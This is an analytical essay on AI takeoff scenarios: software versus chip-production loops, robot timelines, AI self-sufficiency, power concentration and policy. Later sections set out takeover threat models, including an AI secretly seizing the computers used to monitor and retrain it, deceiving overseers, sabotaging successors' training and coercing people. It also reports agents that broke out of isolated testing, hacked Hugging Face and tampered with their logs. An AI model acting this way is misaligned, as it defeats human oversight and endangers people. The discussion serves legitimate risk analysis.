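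Combining the software forecasts with the delays in chip making gives a rough idea of the earliest dates. Suppose the automated coder arrives in mid-2028 and AI as good as the best chip engineers follows a year later (the one-year gap is an invented figure). A fab announced then, and built by human workers at TSMC's recent pace of 15 to 20 months, would start production between autumn 2030 and early 2031. So even if software advances quickly, the chip production loop could hardly close before the early 2030s, unless robots improve unexpectedly soon. New designs for existing fabs could have an effect about a year earlier.

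*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an intelligence explosion, then a technology explosion that fits a century of progress into a decade or less, then an industrial explosion. Industry comes last in this sequence, but Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

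Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. This is their main area of agreement with people who expect slower change. The AI Futures Project now says its dates assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down. This simplification is reasonable for programming but much larger for mines, power plants and fabs.

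### Compute and the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding a company that aims to automate all work, think the idea of an "intelligence explosion" is misleading. In *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Besiroglu told Dwarkesh Patel that it was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities at the same time. On this view, hardware is the main route to advanced AI, and AI has to spread through much of the economy to speed up hardware progress.

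Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the economic argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. They estimate that formal research accounts for only about 0.4 points, or a fifth, of that growth, while about half comes from giving workers more equipment. They expect software research to run short of chips for experiments, and getting more chips takes physical work. AI could speed up that work only if companies used it throughout the chip supply chain and probably also in the industries that feed into that chain.

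They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The other eight required handling samples, using equipment or managing long projects. An AI that could do all this could already do most other jobs, so they expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it takes over research.

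This prediction has not held for AI research. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development largely by itself, but it does not do a comparable share of ordinary work that way. Medical scientists were a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers, though they may be a better guide to chip research, where engineers have to run physical experiments.

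Erdil expected AI to become able to do everything a remote worker can do in about 2045. Besiroglu expected it to take roughly five years, or 20%, less. They reasoned from the compute used for the largest training runs, which grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over about ten years. AI gained a major new ability with roughly every three orders of magnitude, first playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning and writing code. Besiroglu thought that only three or four more orders of magnitude were possible before data centres, power plants and fabs took up a sizeable part of world output. That would be enough for about one more major ability at the old pace, and they thought AI still lacked several, such as staying coherent over long projects.

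Since then AI has become much better at long projects, which should shorten these dates. Besiroglu did say in advance what would change his mind, and it was more demanding. He wanted to see AI take on long, unfamiliar tasks of many kinds, such as playing a newly released video game to the end, and not just tasks in particular software environments. Most of the progress that Greenblatt and Chan and colleagues report is in software. (Researchers who share the emphasis on compute also disagree among themselves. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's estimate for transformative economic growth as 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett's as 10 to 15.)

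These dates are for remote work, so they don't include robots either. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a late start, but they expect the economy to double every year once AI can do the work.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, puts the compute-centred view into equations. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output goes back into compute. According to 80,000 Hours, the default run starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. Five years later the economy has doubled in size and is growing by 20% a year. After 15 years it is 30 times its original size and growing by 50% a year, with 500 billion AI workers.

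That is explosive growth without a separate software explosion, but it doesn't show when robots could build fabs, because the model doesn't distinguish manual from mental work. Tasks differ only in how much compute AI needs to do them, so the model treats repairing a lithography machine like writing a letter, but with a higher compute requirement. Epoch AI's economists acknowledge that the distinction probably matters a great deal. They left it out partly because nobody has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or of how robots turn computing power into work.

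Two other simplifications could make the 15-year figure too short. In the model, a single planner who wants the best outcome for everyone makes all the investment decisions, whereas in reality rival companies, lenders and governments would make them. The model also represents shortages of chip-making capacity only as a cost that rises when the economy tries to expand compute quickly. But the model leaves out any effect of AI on research outside chips and software, and its builders think this omission may make its growth estimates too low.

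The compute-centred view does help estimate when the present way of adding chips will run into trouble. At the recent growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, Besiroglu's three or four orders of magnitude would last five or six years from 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise concludes that compute can keep growing at its present pace until 2030, and lists shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons it would stop sooner. 80,000 Hours notes that AI data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity. If their use doubled every year, after seven years they would need more electricity than the world uses today.

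Around 2030 or soon after, human workers will probably find it hard to keep expanding compute at the current rate. If AI and robots can do much of the building by then, growth could continue or accelerate. Otherwise, compute may grow more slowly than it does now for several years, which would also slow a software loop that needs more chips.

### Decades of adjustment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that after a technology is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around it, which takes much longer than the invention. Their standard example is electric power, which showed little benefit in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, because factories had to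 change their layout and working methods before electric motors were of much use.

As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and expect AI to be transformative over a "timescale of decades". They also think AI is unlikely to become powerful enough to escape human control.

This argument applies more strongly to chip production than to chip design. A handful of companies dominate advanced chips, and each has a strong reason to use tools that speed up its engineers, so better design methods don't have to spread through the whole economy. Chip production involves mining, chemicals, construction, power and transport, where thousands of firms and many government offices would have to change what they do. But a new, fully automated factory would have no old layout or habits to change, so it could avoid much of the reorganisation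 that delayed electrification. 80,000 Hours adds that AI workers could step into existing jobs, and so might spread faster than earlier technologies did.

Critics of recursive self-improvement question the software loop itself. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that getting good at solving problems requires access to those problems, which comes only through slow, difficult contact with the real world. An AI that automates AI research would become excellent at AI research, because that is where it gets practice, but it would not learn from that how to run a hospital or a mine. Companies would first have to put AI to work in those places, at considerable expense and with many failures.

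If Reed is right, robots would need to work for years in real factories before AI understood factories well, so developers couldn't follow the usual order of creating a generally superhuman AI in a data centre and then asking it to design robots. Chan and colleagues accept a milder version of this view. They note that AI can learn quickly in mathematics and programming because it gets immediate feedback, while fields such as biology may depend on slower, more expensive feedback. Reed probably goes too far in treating each field as separate. General language models can already control a simulated humanoid robot with some success, so some of what AI learns elsewhere carries over to physical work.

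A large number of AI researchers may also achieve less than you would expect. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only to the extent that the research can be divided into separate tasks, and 20 million researchers can't do the second step before finishing the first. But a second copy of a factory is as useful as the first, which is one more reason to expect hardware to start slowly but be dependable once it does.

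The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly favour either side. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's rapidly growing revenue and a breakthrough in mathematics, but also AI's continuing trouble running a business. A robot-run supply chain would require skills much closer to running a business than to mathematics.

### What AI researchers said in a survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about both physical and mental work. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date shouldn't be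 later than the first, let alone 69 years later. The respondents evidently hadn't settled on a view, and small changes in wording produced very different answers.

The same survey included a question about an argument close to Good's, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. 80,000 Hours reports that respondents typically gave it a 40% to 60% chance of being broadly correct. Because "nearly all research and development" includes research on chips and robots, this result isn't evidence that software alone would be enough. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly more capable than people within two years of matching them. 80,000 Hours thinks that estimate is too low.

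The available figures for robots are mostly about production capacity. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that converted car factories could produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. A shortage of robot bodies would therefore not last long once there was a reason to build them. None of the forecasters discussed here gives a date for when robots will be skilled enough to be worth building in such numbers.

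### What would change forecasters' minds

CSET warns that new data on AI research may not settle these disputes, because people with different views also make different assumptions about how the research works. If a company reported that AI does 90% of its research, some would expect an explosion while others would point to the remaining 10%. Observations are more useful if people agree beforehand on what would count against their views. For the first question in the table, Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide research spending among human staff, chips for experiments and chips for AI workers.

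| Point of disagreement | Those who expect fast change think | Those who expect slow change think | Observation that would move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for experiments | AI researchers can learn enough from small experiments | Better software requires ever larger experiments | Whether a company's software progress keeps accelerating for a year or more while its stock of chips stays the same |
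| Speed of robot learning | Better general AI will soon make robots skilful | Robots need years of practice in real workplaces | How much practice a robot needs before it can do an unfamiliar repair in a working factory with nobody standing by |
| Time to build fabs | AI will remove most of the delay | Physical processes and a few specialised suppliers set the pace | Whether new fabs start production in well under 15 months, and whether the wait for lithography machines shrinks as well |
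| Permission to build | Profit and rivalry between countries will overcome resistance | Permits, grid connections and local opposition will hold projects up for years | How long projects that already have money and equipment wait for approval |

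## How physical capability changes the risk from advanced AI

The date when robots can run the chip supply chain matters for safety as well as the speed of takeoff. Today's AI depends on people for electricity, repairs and replacement chips. An AI that turned against humanity would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive, and people could still cut off its supplies. Robots that could do this work would remove both protections. But people might lose control of AI during a fast software takeoff, before robots could do much. Some researchers consider that the more urgent danger.

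### Why an AI might need people

The case for treating robots as the turning point has three premises:

1. AI runs on chips, electricity and repair work that people supply.
2. If those people died, the AI would soon stop running.
3. An AI with long-term goals would avoid destroying what keeps it running.

It follows that such an AI would not kill everyone until machines could maintain and replace its hardware without human help.

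AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives details supporting the first two premises. Power plants have many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. AI chips last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can do each step of making new ones. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' minds. A very capable AI might learn all of this, but it couldn't be sure of its skills without practising them. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on work it had never done. A data centre would probably lose power long before its chips wore out, so an unprepared AI would have much less than five years to learn.

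Ajeya Cotra of METR calls the turning point a "completely self-sufficient AI population". She means AI systems that, with their supporting chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. AI would have to reach this point before it could kill everyone without also destroying itself.

Self-sufficiency isn't quite the same as closing the chip production loop. If robots did 99% of the work of making chips, production could grow very fast, but it would stop if the people who did the last 1% died. A system could also be self-sufficient and grow far more slowly than today's chip industry. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the minimum for self-sufficiency "adequacy", the point at which machines can keep a sector going without people, however badly. She uses "parity" for the point at which removing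 the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" for the point at which removing the people would speed it up.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and supremacy about three years after that. She expects chip making, power and the rest of AI production to follow, because the resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data. She thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would rely on an automated military and AI could easily take over if it tried.

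Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do without humans. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Six years earlier, he watched small robots deliver lunches on a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. They worked, but they still aren't widespread. He expects humanoid robots to need another 10 to 20 years after the first good prototype before they are cheap, durable and numerous enough.

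Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, in which case better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Lee doubts that current robot hands are good enough, and points out that a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on those workers' skills, because automating them is profitable, or that AI will be able to work things out by trial and error. The first answer is convincing for a TSMC engineer's job but weaker for the thousands of obscure jobs further up the supply chain, where a company would earn little by training a specialised AI. Cotra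 expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, so her predicted date depends heavily on robots that can handle work they haven't seen before.

### How many people are enough?

AI's dependence on people will probably shrink gradually, and the intermediate stages may matter more than full independence. Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI now takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

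If the number today is 30 million, it would have to halve about 15 times to reach 1,000, or once every eight months for ten years. Lee instead expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of a typical job, with people doing the rest. At the same level of production, that would leave between 300,000 and 1.5 million people. Many of them would also have to be in particular places. If a fab needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

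The people who do physical work for AI might not need much training. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people altogether, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. AI would then depend less on rare experts while still needing people for physical work.

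### Gaining control before robots are ready

The self-sufficiency argument is about extinction, but an AI could take lasting control of the world without killing everyone. Cotra accepts this. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, gives the example of the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people and after which a country of nine million surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could wait for robots before doing anything worse. But the Dutch surrendered to an army with soldiers and aircraft, so although their surrender shows that a conqueror need not kill many people, it doesn't show that one can succeed without physical force.

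An AI without robots would have to rely on people for physical force. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman described several ways it could do so. It could steal money and hire people under false pretences. It could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, in return for data centres and robot factories. It could also threaten governments with weapons that take more knowledge than equipment to make. Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which most of the fighters were local allies. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to trade data centres and robot factories for an AI's technology. Shulman replied that a government might if it feared that a rival would otherwise accept the offer.

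These possibilities seriously weaken the claim that a takeover has to wait for robots. But they don't make an early takeover easy, because each requires many people to keep cooperating, and people could still find and destroy the large data centres the AI runs on. Shulman therefore expects an early attempt to involve secrecy if possible.

An AI could also wait while people build the machines it needs to take over. In what Shulman treats as the central case, AI secretly gains control of the computers that people use to monitor and retrain it, then keeps working as usual. The results look good, so people build more fabs, more robots and eventually automated armies. One day the machines disobey an order. The robots make this takeover impossible to resist by force, but people lose control much earlier, when the software safeguards fail.

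Waiting has risks for the AI too. People might discover what it has done, or replace it with a newer system that has different goals. Meanwhile, it has to keep producing work that satisfies its overseers, including work on how to catch AI like itself. Shulman thought no human conspiracy had ever faced such a difficult task. This was one reason he put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five rather than higher.

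People might also notice an AI preparing for independence. AI Impacts argues that it would be easier to notice an AI practising chip making, or running its own electricity grid, than to detect its intentions. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, similarly argues that the machinery an AI would need would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide. But this mainly protects against an AI that builds in secret. If companies are automating fabs for profit, a loyal AI and a hostile one would do the same visible work. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further, predicting that people will hand over important systems "willingly and enthusiastically", so AI won't have to seize them.

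AI might not need conventional robots to become self-sufficient. Cotra suggests a far more intelligent AI could direct laboratory research on tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Such machines would bypass most of the industrial supply chain. Lee thinks developing them could take decades. This is the most speculative path to self-sufficiency, but also the one that people could not see coming by counting robots.

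### Harm that needs no robots

The third premise covers only AI with long-term goals. It doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own future, or to people who use AI as a weapon.

A cyberattack, for example, requires only computers. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents do security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident involved several of the abilities that a takeover would require, though it was nowhere near one.

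AI that helps design pathogens is another danger that doesn't depend on robots, since people could carry out the physical steps. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues studied whether an attack with such a pathogen could cause human extinction. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) reports their conclusion that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in communities that had cut themselves off.

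Vermeer and his colleagues listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. They included the last because an AI would still have work to do after society collapsed, so it would need to be self-sufficient to finish the attack as well as to survive it. Self-sufficiency matters much less for a disaster that kills a large part of humanity, which most people would want to prevent just as urgently.

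According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these are software skills, which a software takeoff could improve quickly.

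### Why a software-only takeoff could be more dangerous

Chan and colleagues focus on software because it could advance quickly and out of public view. Companies use their newest AI internally before they release it, so they could automate most of their research without outsiders knowing. As people did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, could also sabotage the training of its successors.

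Faster progress makes all of these risks worse. If progress became ten times as fast as it is today, five years' worth would happen during a six-month safety review, and the system under review would be obsolete by the time the review finished.

Governments are poorly prepared to respond that quickly. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Detection relies mostly on AI developers' own tests, and models may behave differently during testing.

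Society's defences often depend on physical work that AI can't yet speed up much. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could accelerate the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. Suppose a vaccine takes two months to design and ten to make and deliver. AI that designed it ten times as fast would save less than two months, while robots that doubled the speed of manufacture and delivery would save five.

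This comparison gives a reason to want *more* physical capability, at least in medicine. The difference is smaller in cyber defence, because AI can find and fix weaknesses as fast as it can exploit them, though organisations may be slow to install the fixes.

Hardware growth gives more warning than software progress. Fabs and lithography machines take a long time to order and build, and power plants are visible in satellite images. A takeoff that depended on this equipment and construction would leave time for several rounds of testing and lawmaking. Governments could still watch the factories go up and do nothing, or build even faster because a rival was building too.

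The two arguments are compatible because one is about adding hardware to a takeoff and the other is about a takeoff that needs it. If software alone has already produced an AI that people can't control, adding robots makes things worse by letting the AI operate without people. But learning that AI could advance far beyond people only with new chips and factories would be fairly good news, since it would rule out the most sudden takeoffs. In the "bumpy" scenario, where software improves quickly and then stalls, people might have years to find out whether they could trust the new AI before letting it run factories.

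That delay would help only if the AI couldn't gain control with the skills it already had, and if people used the time to check. The self-sufficiency argument is therefore most useful for judging when extinction becomes a practical option for a hostile AI, and is a poor guide to when people should start to worry. Cotra herself says safety measures shouldn't wait until AI is obviously self-sufficient.

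### Who would gain power

Even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted, different kinds of takeoff would favour different owners. Davidson and colleagues expect power to be most concentrated if software improvements alone are enough to drive takeoff, because progress would then depend on chips that already exist.

| Loops that drive the explosion | Who controls it | Countries most likely to take part | Concentration of power |
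|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with influence from the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | These owners and suppliers, plus owners of mines, construction firms and power plants | The countries above, China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

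Most AI chips and most leading AI developers are in the United States. A large enough software explosion could put one company far ahead of everyone else, and its leaders might then use AI to seize political power. If progress also required better chips, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, and Taiwan could do the same with TSMC's manufacturing.

Once AI and robots were building factories, the advantage would shift to countries that can expand industry quickly. China has a huge industrial base, and the Gulf states have energy and permissive rules. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian countries might do better at this stage than democracies, partly because they can hold down consumption and reinvest more. A Forethought podcast raises the possibility that such countries could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to build advanced AI.

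Spreading power among more countries doesn't necessarily spread it among more people. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. A government with automated factories and weapons would need citizens for neither. He compares it to a state that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. A small country could also become a major military power if it had enough raw materials. So the last row of the table could describe a world with many powerful governments and very little popular control over any of them.

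Chan and colleagues see similar dangers arising earlier, at the software stage. A small group with secret access to the best AI could outmanoeuvre courts, legislatures and rival companies that lacked comparable AI. The need for hardware would slow such a group down if it first had to persuade chip makers and power companies to cooperate.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as an otherwise identical rival. If both keep doubling every year, the ratio stays at four. For one country's output to make the others' negligible by comparison, the bigger economy must also grow faster.

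Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers how that might happen. Once output can buy more AI workers and robots, a larger economy can do more research and improve its technology faster. In the simplest version, each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. Its output at time *t* is then

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant that is the same for every country.

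Suppose that one bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows by 10% a year, while the rest of the world has 40% and grows by 6.7%. These are starting rates, and both rise over time. After nine years, the first bloc has about 86% of world output. Less than a year later it has 98%. (The formula reaches infinity in the tenth year, but most of the gap has opened by then.)

The first obstacle is trade between other countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all the other countries traded freely with each other, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a single country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson finds this plausible for a country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would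 give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines that cutting off trade reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months, and it might accept that loss in exchange for permanent dominance. But this calculation treats output as a single quantity. If the United States lost access to ASML's machines, it might recover quickly in steel and cars while its chip production, on which its AI depends, stayed low for much longer.

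Davidson takes more seriously the objection that countries that are behind can copy the leader. The leader has to make each discovery, while others can steal designs, take products apart or train their own AI on the output of the leader's. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country. American AI companies would earn a great deal by telling German factories how to build robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies despite strong opposition. Davidson thinks a group that had seized power might do this, as might an alliance of democracies that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

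A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that secrets would leak much less once AI did the research, because no human employees would know them. Even a small country might then outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This is a good point about research secrets, but a rival could still buy a robot and dismantle it to learn how it works. The conditions are also hard to meet. Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, but a country about to become irrelevant would have a strong motive to attack while it still could. An industrial lead that takes years to build would give rivals more time to attack than a sudden software lead.

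Members of a winning bloc might also worry that some of their own partners would later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might prefer never to start. Davidson doubts that this worry would prevent a bloc from outgrowing the rest, because a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country's government could stop any part of the country from breaking away.

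A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, where almost all of the Sun's energy goes. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

A single company would find this much harder. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before competitors catch up with its AI. To match the rest of the world's physical capital of about $400 trillion in that time, the company would have to double its stock every month. At his estimate of about one doubling a year, it would need nearly nine years. He later judged monthly doubling more plausible if a software explosion had already produced very advanced technology, but the company would also have to stop its own government from intervening.

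### What governments could do

If the main danger is a hidden software takeoff, governments need information from inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, how companies decide to give AI a larger role, and what goes wrong. Independent auditors could test new systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

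Reporting is a light burden compared with slowing research, and it would also help someone who worries mainly about robots, because in Shulman's central case the first failure is in software. But a report doesn't stop anything, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider rules that take effect in advance, such as limits on how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period, or a requirement to test some systems on isolated networks. Such rules could delay medical cures and other benefits, and a government could abuse them by holding back every company except one it favoured.

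Monitoring chips and fabs is well suited to a takeoff that depends on hardware, because a few companies make the essential chipmaking machines and large data centres are easy to find. Shulman thinks this concentrated supply chain is protective mainly because it offers a chance to agree on global rules before anything goes wrong. Inspectors could help verify an international agreement, and governments could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular AI research projects in an emergency.

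Counting new chips would reveal little about a software explosion, though, because the explosion would run on chips that companies already own. Inspectors would have to monitor what those chips were doing, which is much more intrusive than counting them. Any threshold based on the number of chips would also go out of date. If software became ten times as efficient each year, a system that needed 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in two years. The countries that control the chip supply could also use that control to keep others permanently behind, which might provoke the conflict that monitoring was meant to prevent.

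A third kind of policy, based on the self-sufficiency argument, would keep AI dependent on people. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI proposed banning humanoid robots and other machines that can do physical work only humans can do now, to "make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". Limits on automated factories would also preserve some of the bargaining power that Binder expects workers and citizens to lose. Factories are large and hard to hide, so inspectors could check compliance more easily than they could check a company's software.

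The economic case against such limits is strong. Automated industry could make houses, hospitals and vaccines as well as weapons, and Binder estimates that within a decade or so it could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. He also doubts that limits would last, because factories would move to places without them. Even an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover every other country that could import the technology.

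A ban on humanoids alone might also fail to keep AI dependent on people. Lee expects specialised machines to do most of the work anyway, so AI could come to need far fewer people even if no humanoids were built. A narrower rule could keep people in charge of a few steps that are hard to replace, such as installing lithography machines, and keep automated weapons off networks that AI systems can reach. That would cost much less than a general ban, but an AI or a government could still bribe or threaten the few people involved.

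Cotra would map the whole supply chain, count how many people each part needs, and then track how quickly that number falls. Companies may resist disclosing how their factories work, and the count would miss any path to self-sufficiency that bypassed those factories. The count would at least show whether AI still depended on millions of people spread around the world or on a few thousand in places that someone could control.
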